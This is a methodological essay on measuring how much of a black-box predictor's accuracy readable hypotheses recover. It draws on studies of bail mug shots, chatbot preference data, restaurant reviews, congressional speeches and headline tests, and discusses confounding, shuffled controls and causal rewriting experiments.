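In a precursor to this work, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied photographs and had people, rather than a language model, name the differences. They looked at judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. According to Dell and Rambachan, the mug shot was the most important predictor of the decision, after accounting for the charge, prior record and demographics. It also added information beyond known facial features and the guesses of people paid to guess accurately. Known facial features left about 78% of the photograph's predictive signal unexplained.

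The predictor was a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, which estimated the probability of detention from the photograph alone. Comparing real faces with high and low scores would have been confusing, because two such faces differ in age, hair, lighting and much else. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore wanted pairs of nearly identical faces with different scores. The obvious way to make one is to change the pixels x of a photograph in whichever direction raises the predicted risk r fastest:

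x′ = x + η∇r(x)

where η is the size of the step. This raises the score but ruins the face, since almost every direction in the space of possible images leads away from anything that looks like a person. The solution was to train a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and to change z instead:

z′ = z + η∇r(g(z))

Every step then decodes to a realistic face. As a check, applying the method to an age predictor made the faces grow visibly older.

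People who looked at the pairs for detention said the faces differed in how well-groomed they were, and well-groomed defendants were less likely to be detained. Ludwig and Mullainathan then changed the faces in a direction unrelated to grooming, and people named a second feature, being heavy-faced, which also goes with less detention. New raters scored held-out photographs on both features. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. These gaps are large compared with the overall detention rate of about 23%, and both exceed the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences.

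Yet the two features and all the previously known ones together explain just 27% of the variation in the predictor's scores. The known features probably account for most of that. If they leave 78% unexplained on the same measure, they explain 22% by themselves, and the two new features add about 5 percentage points, or about 6% of the variation that was unexplained before.

A feature can matter a great deal to a defendant and still add little accuracy. Suppose ratings of heavy-facedness follow a bell curve and detention falls steadily as they rise. A gap of 7 percentage points in detention rates between the top and bottom quarters then implies a correlation of about 0.065 with the decision, which explains about 0.4% of its variation. Judges' decisions depend on many things, most of which a photograph doesn't capture.

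The 27% also isn't comparable to the 84% for case notes, because the 27% describes the predictor's scores, including accidental patterns, rather than the judges' decisions. Other researchers have since used the same pipeline on electrocardiograms, which led to a new marker of sudden cardiac death, but Dell and Rambachan don't give a share for that study.

### Choices between chatbot answers

Chatbot developers collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, a language model that predicts the choice, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the SAE approach in *What's in My Human Feedback?* to find out what people preferred in the answers they chose. Their results provide the best evidence on why recovered shares vary, because they applied one procedure to several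 datasets and compared the results with two benchmarks.

Each dataset had its own SAE, trained on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. Each SAE had 32 features, with an average of four active per pair. Unlike the SAEs in HypotheSAEs, these allow negative activations. A feature for emojis is positive if the first answer uses more of them and negative if the second does, so the SAE doesn't need separate features for the two cases.

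A logistic regression on the 32 activations then predicted the choice. The two benchmarks were a logistic regression on the 1,536 differences between the embeddings and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters. The shares in the last two columns use a chance baseline of 0.5.

| Dataset | AUC, SAE features | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model | Share of embeddings' gain | Share of reward model's gain |
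|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 94% | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 98% | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 89% | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 80% | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 59% | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 84% | 67% |

LMArena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment come from conversations about people's values, and the Reddit data comes from votes on comments. HH-RLHF was collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

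The SAE features do almost as well as the reward model on LMArena, where a few broad properties seem to decide many votes. Formatting differs in 45% of the pairs, and headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowers it by 31 points.

On HH-RLHF the features recover only 30% of the reward model's gain, but most of the loss occurs before the SAE is involved, since the embeddings themselves recover just 51%. This is perhaps partly because the embeddings cover the answers but not the prompt. A clarifying question can be a good answer to a vague request and an annoying one to a clear request, but a regression on the answers alone has to give it the same weight in both cases. When Movva and colleagues let the regression combine the prompt and the answer, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. That is still far below the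 reward model's 0.789, so the missing prompt explains at most part of the gap, unless embeddings represent the combination badly.

All of these shares would probably be lower on a full set of chatbot conversations. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because an embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

### Activations are not yet sentences

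The 67% and 84% averages are shares recovered by the SAE's activations, not by written hypotheses. In the inflation survey, the share was 77% for SAE features and 51% after a language model put those features into words.

Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the features. For each description, a smaller model then judged which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs had more of the property, or that neither did. On average, these judgments correlated significantly with the activations for 19.6 of the 32 features, and the mean correlation was 0.33. Replacing the activations with the judgments would therefore mean using rather different variables. The recovered share might fall a lot, or hardly at all, as with the Congress speeches, where annotation did not reduce accuracy. Running the regression on the judgments would show how much it falls.

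Some evidence suggests that the descriptions match people's reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active on the same pair and found a match for 60.4%. It found a match for 33.3% when the four features were instead chosen at random from the inactive ones. The 27-point difference is a better measure of agreement than the 60.4%, because broad descriptions match many explanations by chance.

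A readable feature can also help change a model, however much accuracy the full set recovers. LMArena voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. When the team reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of that feature and trained a reward model on the result, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its performance on other tests didn't get noticeably worse. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the original labels on these pairs led the reward model to score unsafe answers higher.

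Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an SAE into the reward model itself. They report better performance than conventional reward models, which would mean a recovered share above 100% against those benchmarks. But their SAE has 16 times as many features as the language model's internal state has entries. For a Llama model with 4,096 entries, that is 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at once. They can trace a score back to named features, but the whole list is too long for a person to read. They also keep training the layers that feed the SAE while its own weights stay fixed, so the features can adapt to the preference data, which HypotheSAEs does not allow.

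### Putting the shares on one scale

An AUC share and an R² share are on different scales, even for the same hypotheses and benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's predictions correlate at 0.40 with a yes/no outcome and the hypotheses' predictions correlate at 0.20. R² is the square of the correlation, so the R² share is 0.04/0.16, or 25%. But an AUC's distance from 0.5 is roughly proportional to the correlation when the signal is modest. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases and bell-shaped scores, the AUCs would be about 0.73 and 0.61, and the AUC share would be 49%.

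Squaring an AUC share therefore gives a rough estimate of the corresponding share of explained variation. The estimates for preference data in the table below are averages of the datasets' squared shares.

| Data | Readable inputs | Benchmark | Reported share | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection notes | 5 themes | Embedding predictor | 84% of AUC gain | about 71% |
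| Preference data | 32 SAE features | Embedding regression | 84% of AUC gain | about 73% |
| Preference data | 32 SAE features | Fine-tuned reward model | 67% of AUC gain | about 49% |
| Inflation survey | 20 named concepts | Hand-coded features | 51% of R² gain | 51% |
| Mug shots | 2 new features and all known ones | The predictor's own scores | 27% of variation | 27% |

On the common scale, the preference data and the inflation survey are about equal, although their reported figures are 67% and 51%. The case notes are still far ahead of the mug shots. However, 27% of the variation in an ideal predictor's scores would correspond to about 52% of its AUC gain, so comparing 84% with 27% exaggerates the difference.

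The conversion doesn't remove every difference between the studies, because the mug-shot network isn't an ideal predictor, and the inflation survey has a structured baseline and uses human coding as its benchmark. The last column shows which gaps are mostly due to the measure, but it is too rough to rank studies that are 10 or 20 points apart.

### What could explain the remaining differences

The share recovered depends on the strength of the benchmark. In the preference data, switching from the embedding regression to the reward model lowers the average share from 84% to 67% without any change to the features. The case-notes study used the weaker kind of benchmark, so its 84% shouldn't be compared with the 67% for preference data. If a fine-tuned model had the same advantage over embeddings in the case notes as it has on average in the preference data, where the embeddings recover 77% of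 its gain, the five themes would recover about 65%. Nobody knows whether it would, since the themes came from notes rather than pairs of answers.

The share recovered also depends heavily on the dataset. Movva and colleagues found shares ranging from 30% to 93%, even though they used the same embedding model, number of features and kind of reward model throughout. The datasets differ in several ways at once, including their size, their prompts, how the answers were produced and who judged them, so the experiments don't show which property of the data is responsible.

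Using more hypotheses doesn't always recover a larger share. The highest share of explained variation from written hypotheses comes from the study with the fewest, which used five themes. For the preference data, the team also tried SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features, and the larger ones didn't predict choices better on average. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies a similar method to six preference datasets, likewise attributes much of the signal to 5 to 10 concepts. For the Congress speeches, by contrast, the limit of 20 hypotheses was the only source of loss. Extra features can still give researchers more to study. On Community Alignment, the SAE with 128 features had 72 distinct ones with faithful descriptions, compared with 24 for the SAE with 32, so a researcher would have three times as many findings to look at for about the same accuracy.

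Breadth is harder to assess. The theme "Absent, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse" covers three situations, and the other four themes are also broad. Heavy-facedness is much narrower, perhaps partly because the studies built their comparisons differently. The language model read real notes from the two ends of the score, which differ in many ways and so are easier to describe in general terms, while people looking at an altered mug shot saw one face change in a few specific ways.

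Baron and colleagues had good reason not to alter the notes. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of anyone generating hypotheses by altering text to change a trained predictor's output. Moving an embedding in one direction shifts many concepts at once, and SAE features are poor controls for rewriting text. Asking a language model to rewrite a note so that it scores higher doesn't work either, because the researchers would have to describe the property they are trying to discover.

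As a result, the effect of breadth can't be separated from the effect of using photographs instead of text. The effect of who names the differences can't be isolated either, because people named the features of faces and a language model named the themes in notes. The lower share for mug shots might be due to the namers, the narrow comparisons, or the difficulty of putting faces into words. Dell and Rambachan point out that people and language models are likely to notice different things in the same examples, and that there has been little systematic comparison of the two.

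Some of this would be easy to test. Language models that accept images could describe the same altered faces that people described, and raters could score held-out photographs on both sets of descriptions. People could read the high- and low-scoring case notes and propose five themes of their own. To test the effect of breadth, the researchers could split the five themes into 15 or 20 narrower ones and see whether the share of accuracy recovered changes. The benchmark and the accuracy measure would have to stay the same in each test.

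## Checking what a high recovered share means

A list of hypotheses can recover 90% of a predictor's accuracy and still explain very little. The hypotheses might restate the outcome, reflect something the analyst forgot to control for, or be right about different texts than the predictor is. A high share doesn't rule out any of these problems, so each needs its own test.

### Hypotheses that restate the outcome

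HypoGeniC's hypothesis "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" has an R² of 0.67 on Yelp by itself, compared with 0.775 for the full list of 20 hypotheses. Movva and colleagues object that hypotheses like this essentially restate the rating task. This one doesn't tell a restaurant owner what disappointed the customer.

You can't tell from the scores alone whether a hypothesis just restates the rating. Food poisoning is a reason for a low rating, but it goes with a drop of 2.32 stars, almost as large as the 2.42 for overall disappointment, which is a restatement. A high R² is a warning sign, though a common and specific complaint can also have one ("complains about poor service or unhelpful staff" has 0.60). Someone has to read the sentences. For example, two people could get the list without the scores, before the held-out test, and judge whether a person who already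 knew the rating would learn anything from each sentence.

The analyst can then drop the restatements, refit the regression and report the share with and without them. Another option is to move the restatement into the baseline, as with structured variables. HypoGeniC's other 19 hypotheses add 0.105 to the restatement's 0.67. If the embeddings and the restatement together reached 0.85 (an invented figure), the share would be 0.105/0.18, or 58%, compared with 91% above a baseline of zero. But this method can understate what the other hypotheses contribute. Rude staff lower ratings largely by disappointing customers, so once disappointment is in the baseline, rudeness will seem to add little even where it caused the disappointment. For this reason, dropping the restatements is usually better.

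If accuracy was the only aim, the objection isn't fair, but a list made up mostly of restatements is still hard to justify. A company that wants to estimate ratings for unrated comments has no reason to drop its most predictive question, and the recovered share correctly measures how well that question predicts. But the company could ask the language model for a star rating instead, which is simpler and probably more accurate.

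Headlines don't contain their own click rates, so a hypothesis can't restate the outcome as directly, but it can still lead the annotator model to guess it. HypoGeniC's hypothesis "uses strong emotional language or evokes curiosity" has an AUC of 0.58, equal to that of the best single hypothesis from HypotheSAEs. However, judging whether a headline "evokes curiosity" is close to judging whether people would click on it. Rewording that phrase as something a reader can point to in the headline, such as "leaves out the name of the person it describes", would show how much of the AUC depends on the annotator's guess.

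### Confounding

In Congress, talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others, although parks aren't a particularly partisan subject. Xu, Liu and Ai use this example in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*.

Suppose western and eastern states supply equal numbers of speeches. In the West, 30% of speeches mention parks and 65% come from Republicans. In the East, the figures are 5% and 45%. If the two parties mention parks equally often within each region, Republicans still give 62% of all speeches that mention parks and 53% of the rest. A hypothesis about parks would therefore predict party on held-out speeches and add to the recovered share, even though it would be wrong as a claim about what divides the parties.

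Xu and colleagues deal with this when selecting SAE features. The analyst names the variables to control for, called covariates, and these sort the texts into groups, such as regions. One method, demeaning, subtracts the group average from each feature's activation z and from the outcome y:

z̃ = z − (mean of z in the text's group)

ỹ = y − (mean of y in the text's group)

The L1 regression then runs on z̃ and ỹ. In the parks example, the subtraction removes the West's higher rates of both parks and Republicans, and the feature no longer predicts anything. Reweighting gives each text a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a group of 200 texts counts as much as a group of 2,000.

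Demeaning assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. If it doesn't, the analyst needs interaction terms, which are products of features and covariates. With one feature z and a covariate c that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the regression computes

log-odds = constant + βz + δc + γzc

The effect of z is β outside the group and β + γ inside it. With β = −1 and γ = 2, the effects are −1 and +1, which would roughly cancel in an ordinary regression if the groups were equally large. The method ranks features by the larger of |β| and |γ|, so it would still select z.

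Xu and colleagues tested the methods on the same artificial pairs of bill collections they used for direct prompting. Each collection had 1,200 summaries on six topics, but only the three social-policy topics counted. Each method could propose three hypotheses. Social policy made up the same share of both collections in one version, and 20% of one and 80% of the other in the most uneven version. In a separate test, five subtopics belonged to the first collection before 2011 and to the second afterwards, and the reverse was true of five others. The table shows the F1 between the annotations and the true subtopics, averaged over ten runs.

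| Selection method | Social policy 50% and 50% | 35% and 65% | 20% and 80% | Effect reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 regression | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Demeaning | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interaction terms | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| No selection, random texts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Texts from the true difference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

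When the shares were equal, demeaning with reweighting scored 0.53 and plain selection scored 0.39. When the target topics were rare in one collection, the scores were 0.53 and 0.23. Only interaction terms worked when the effect reversed, but they did badly otherwise, probably because they add a column for every feature-covariate pair, and each column is zero unless the text is in the group and activates the feature. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that reversals are rare in practice, so demeaning with reweighting is a sensible default. Comparing a hypothesis's separation score across groups shows whether its effect reverses.

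Some of the advantage comes from giving the method information about which topics to focus on. The covariates identified the three social-policy topics but put all other bills in one group, so reweighting gave social policy three-quarters of the total weight. Demeaning without this information barely beat plain selection when the shares were equal.

Xu and colleagues also asked two experts per dataset to rate hypotheses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, without telling them which method produced each one. One dataset was the Congress speeches, with a covariate for whether a passage discussed policy or only procedure. The other was transcripts of mathematics lessons, where the outcome was how well the teacher dealt with students' errors and the covariate was how well the teacher managed behaviour. Hypotheses found only by demeaning and reweighting averaged 3.10, and those found only by plain selection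 averaged 2.50. For the lessons, plain selection found teachers directing students to hand out papers, while demeaning and reweighting found teachers prompting students to explain concepts to one another. The covariate was meant to produce this kind of change, but each average comes from only five hypotheses with two ratings each, so the difference in total points, 31 against 25, could easily be due to chance.

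Requests for unanimous consent, which probably reflect majority status more than political beliefs, stayed on the Congress list after the adjustment. No covariate could separate party from majority status in the 109th Congress, because every Republican was in the majority. To separate them, the analyst would also need speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority. Xu and colleagues warn that their methods can't correct for covariates the researcher leaves out.

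Their methods also need categories, so a continuous variable such as age has to be cut into bands. *Glyph* avoids this with double machine learning, which checks concepts one at a time. For a yes/no outcome Y, a concept T and measured confounders W, the model is

log-odds of Y = θT + r(W)

where r can be almost any function. Boosted decision trees estimate it, using other cases than the one they are applied to, and θ is the association that remains after the adjustment. In a hypothesis study, T would be the annotation. Like demeaning, this adjusts only for confounders that someone has measured.

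### Agreement with the predictor, text by text

Two models can be equally accurate but get different texts right. In this invented example, a predictor and two lists of hypotheses each choose the winning headline in ten pairs. Wrong choices are in bold.

| Pair | Winner | Predictor | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | **B** |
| 2 | B | B | B | **A** |
| 3 | A | A | A | **B** |
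| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | A | A | **B** | A |
| 8 | B | **A** | **A** | B |
| 9 | A | **B** | **B** | A |
| 10 | B | **A** | B | B |

All three get seven pairs right, so both lists have a recovered share of 100%. But list 1 makes the same choice as the predictor on eight pairs and list 2 on only four. Two models that are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A rescaled score takes this into account:

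(agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for independent errors. List 1 scores (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52, and list 2 scores −0.43. List 2 therefore describes this predictor poorly, though it may explain well why people click.

When the outcome is noisy, a score above 0 isn't enough to show that two models use the same properties. If a worse headline wins by luck, every good model gets that pair wrong, so even models that use different properties will share many errors. For a better standard, the analyst can train a second black box on a different embedding model and measure how often the two black boxes agree. If they agree on 85% of pairs and the hypotheses agree with the first black box on 80%, the hypotheses are doing about as well as anyone could expect. For star ratings, the analyst can compare the models' predicted ratings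 among reviews with the same actual rating. A high correlation within that group can't arise just because both models predict one star for angry reviews.

The disagreements can also help find missing hypotheses. The analyst can collect one group of training texts that the predictor scores much higher than the hypotheses do and another that it scores much lower, then prompt the interpreter model to describe how the groups differ. This is better than using only the texts where the predictor was right and the hypotheses were wrong, since the predictor will have been right on some of those by luck.

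A hypothesis can agree closely with a predictor for a different reason, because properties often occur together. A predictor might rely on exclamation marks while the hypothesis is "expresses enthusiasm", and the two would agree on most reviews. To check, the analyst can delete the exclamation marks from a few hundred enthusiastic reviews and run the predictor again. A large drop in the predicted ratings would mean that the predictor relies on them. This test takes little computation and needs no new ratings.

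### Control runs with scrambled hypotheses

Research on property inference shows why a good score needs a control. In property inference, a model learns to predict properties that people listed for a word, such as "is a bird", from the word's embedding. Researchers often take success as evidence that the embedding contains those properties. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on embeddings from BERT, an early Google language model, by replacing each word's properties with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

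On a set of 541 nouns, the shuffled properties got an F1 of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the real ones. On a set of numerical ratings, the correlation was 0.30 for the shuffled properties and 0.74 for the real ones. These figures don't support Abdelhalim and colleagues' description of the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones. Filling the whole table with random numbers gave only 0.01 on both sets, so the shuffled properties did far better than meaningless data might be expected to.

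A recovered share can look high even for meaningless properties if the ceiling is low enough. Even when the model had the correct properties as its input, it predicted them with an F1 of only 0.27, which is the ceiling for the real properties. The ceiling for the shuffled ones was 0.13. With 0.01 as the baseline, the real properties achieve 92% of their possible gain and the shuffled ones achieve 75% of theirs.

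In *Prediction is not Explanation*, the fuller study behind this critique, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) also corrupted only the categories, so that a raven might become a fruit or a musical instrument. The F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.23, but the small drop is less surprising given that all the other properties stayed correct. In another test, they replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property. These length differences got a correlation of 0.71, against 0.74 for the real ratings. Each property name has the same length whatever the word is, so a model could probably rank the properties fairly well while ignoring the word. A measure based on each word's nearest neighbours separated the two much better, with 0.30 for the length differences and 0.56 for the real ratings.

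Hypothesis studies predict an outcome from properties rather than properties from an embedding, so these scores don't apply to them directly. But two similar controls are easy to run:

- **Shuffled annotations.** Shuffle each column of yes/no answers across the held-out texts and recalculate the accuracy. It should fall to the naive baseline. If it doesn't, the test itself is faulty, for example because the analyst fitted and scored the regression on the same texts.
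- **Shuffled outcomes.** Shuffle the outcomes in the training set, select 20 features, name them, annotate the held-out texts and predict the real outcomes. The resulting hypotheses describe real properties that the regression picked for no good reason.

Shuffling the outcomes is the more demanding control. Twenty arbitrary properties of restaurant reviews will probably include some praise and some complaints, so they may predict stars fairly well. If the real list recovers 85% and the lists made from shuffled outcomes recover 60% on average, almost any list of readable properties would recover most of the share, and careful selection adds only 25 percentage points. The SAE doesn't need retraining. At the software guide's prices, a run with 2,000 held-out reviews costs about $4, so 20 runs would cost about $80.

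Xu and colleagues' row for random texts is a control of this kind. They gave the language model 20 texts split arbitrarily into two halves and asked what distinguished the halves. The resulting hypotheses did at least as well as plain selection in every test except the one with equal shares. Without this row, plain selection's 0.24 might have looked like partial success.

A description can beat a control and still be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features from two small language models. It labelled each feature with the next word or word fragment that appeared unusually often when the feature was active. None of the 16 fake features had a strong enough association to pass. The experiment then removed real features from the models' computations, one at a time, and checked whether this worsened predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions.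 It did for 45% of the strongly associated features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels were clearly informative, but more than half failed this second test, some perhaps because the effects were too small to detect.

### What a causal claim requires

Random assignment can support a causal reading of hypotheses when the text is the outcome, which is the setting Modarressi and colleagues consider. If a trial assigns a drug at random and patients then describe how they feel, the hypothesis "mentions sleeping better" can describe an effect of the drug. Without randomisation, the same method only describes how the groups' texts differ.

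In the Upworthy tests, the text is part of the treatment, but Upworthy randomised whole packages rather than individual properties. A headline with a question may therefore also be vaguer, shorter or less emotional than its rival. The joint regression adjusts only for the other hypotheses on the list.

To test a single property, a publisher has to change that property and keep the rest of the headline as similar as possible. For "asks the reader a question", the experiment could go like this:

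1. Take 500 headlines without a question, on many subjects.
2. Write two new versions of each, one with a question and one with equally large changes but no question. "This Town Cut Its Water Bills in Half" might become "How Did This Town Cut Its Water Bills in Half?" and "This Town Managed to Halve Its Water Bills".
3. Have annotators who don't know the purpose check both versions against all 20 hypotheses. Rewrite any pair that differs in more than the question.
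4. Show each visitor one of the two versions at random, with the same image.
5. Average the difference in click rates over all 500 pairs, and calculate the standard error from the variation between pairs.

The experiment needs the reworded version without a question because rewording alone can make a headline clumsier and change its appeal. It also needs many headlines, since a single pair would again only compare one whole headline with another. If the click rate is 1.5%, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.35% requires about 100,000 viewers for the questions and as many for the other versions. With 500 headlines, that is 200 viewers per version. More are needed if the effect varies a lot between headlines. Running the benchmark predictor on the rewritten pairs first is a quick way to choose which properties to test, but it doesn't show how people respond to them.

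Language models can write the versions. Modarressi and colleagues mention work by Imai and Nakamura (2024) that uses generative AI to produce texts with selected features changed. Changing only one feature is difficult. Turning a statement into a question often withholds information as well, and the publisher may have to test those two changes separately. Some features can't be changed without also changing the article. For example, a headline about a lost dog can't mention the environment unless the article does too.

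The rewriting experiment makes no sense for the other two datasets, because editing a Yelp review doesn't change how much the customer liked the meal, and editing a speech doesn't change the speaker's party. "Complains about rude staff" may still point to a cause of low ratings, but that cause would be the staff's behaviour, so the restaurant would have to test it by training some of its waiters and comparing the ratings.
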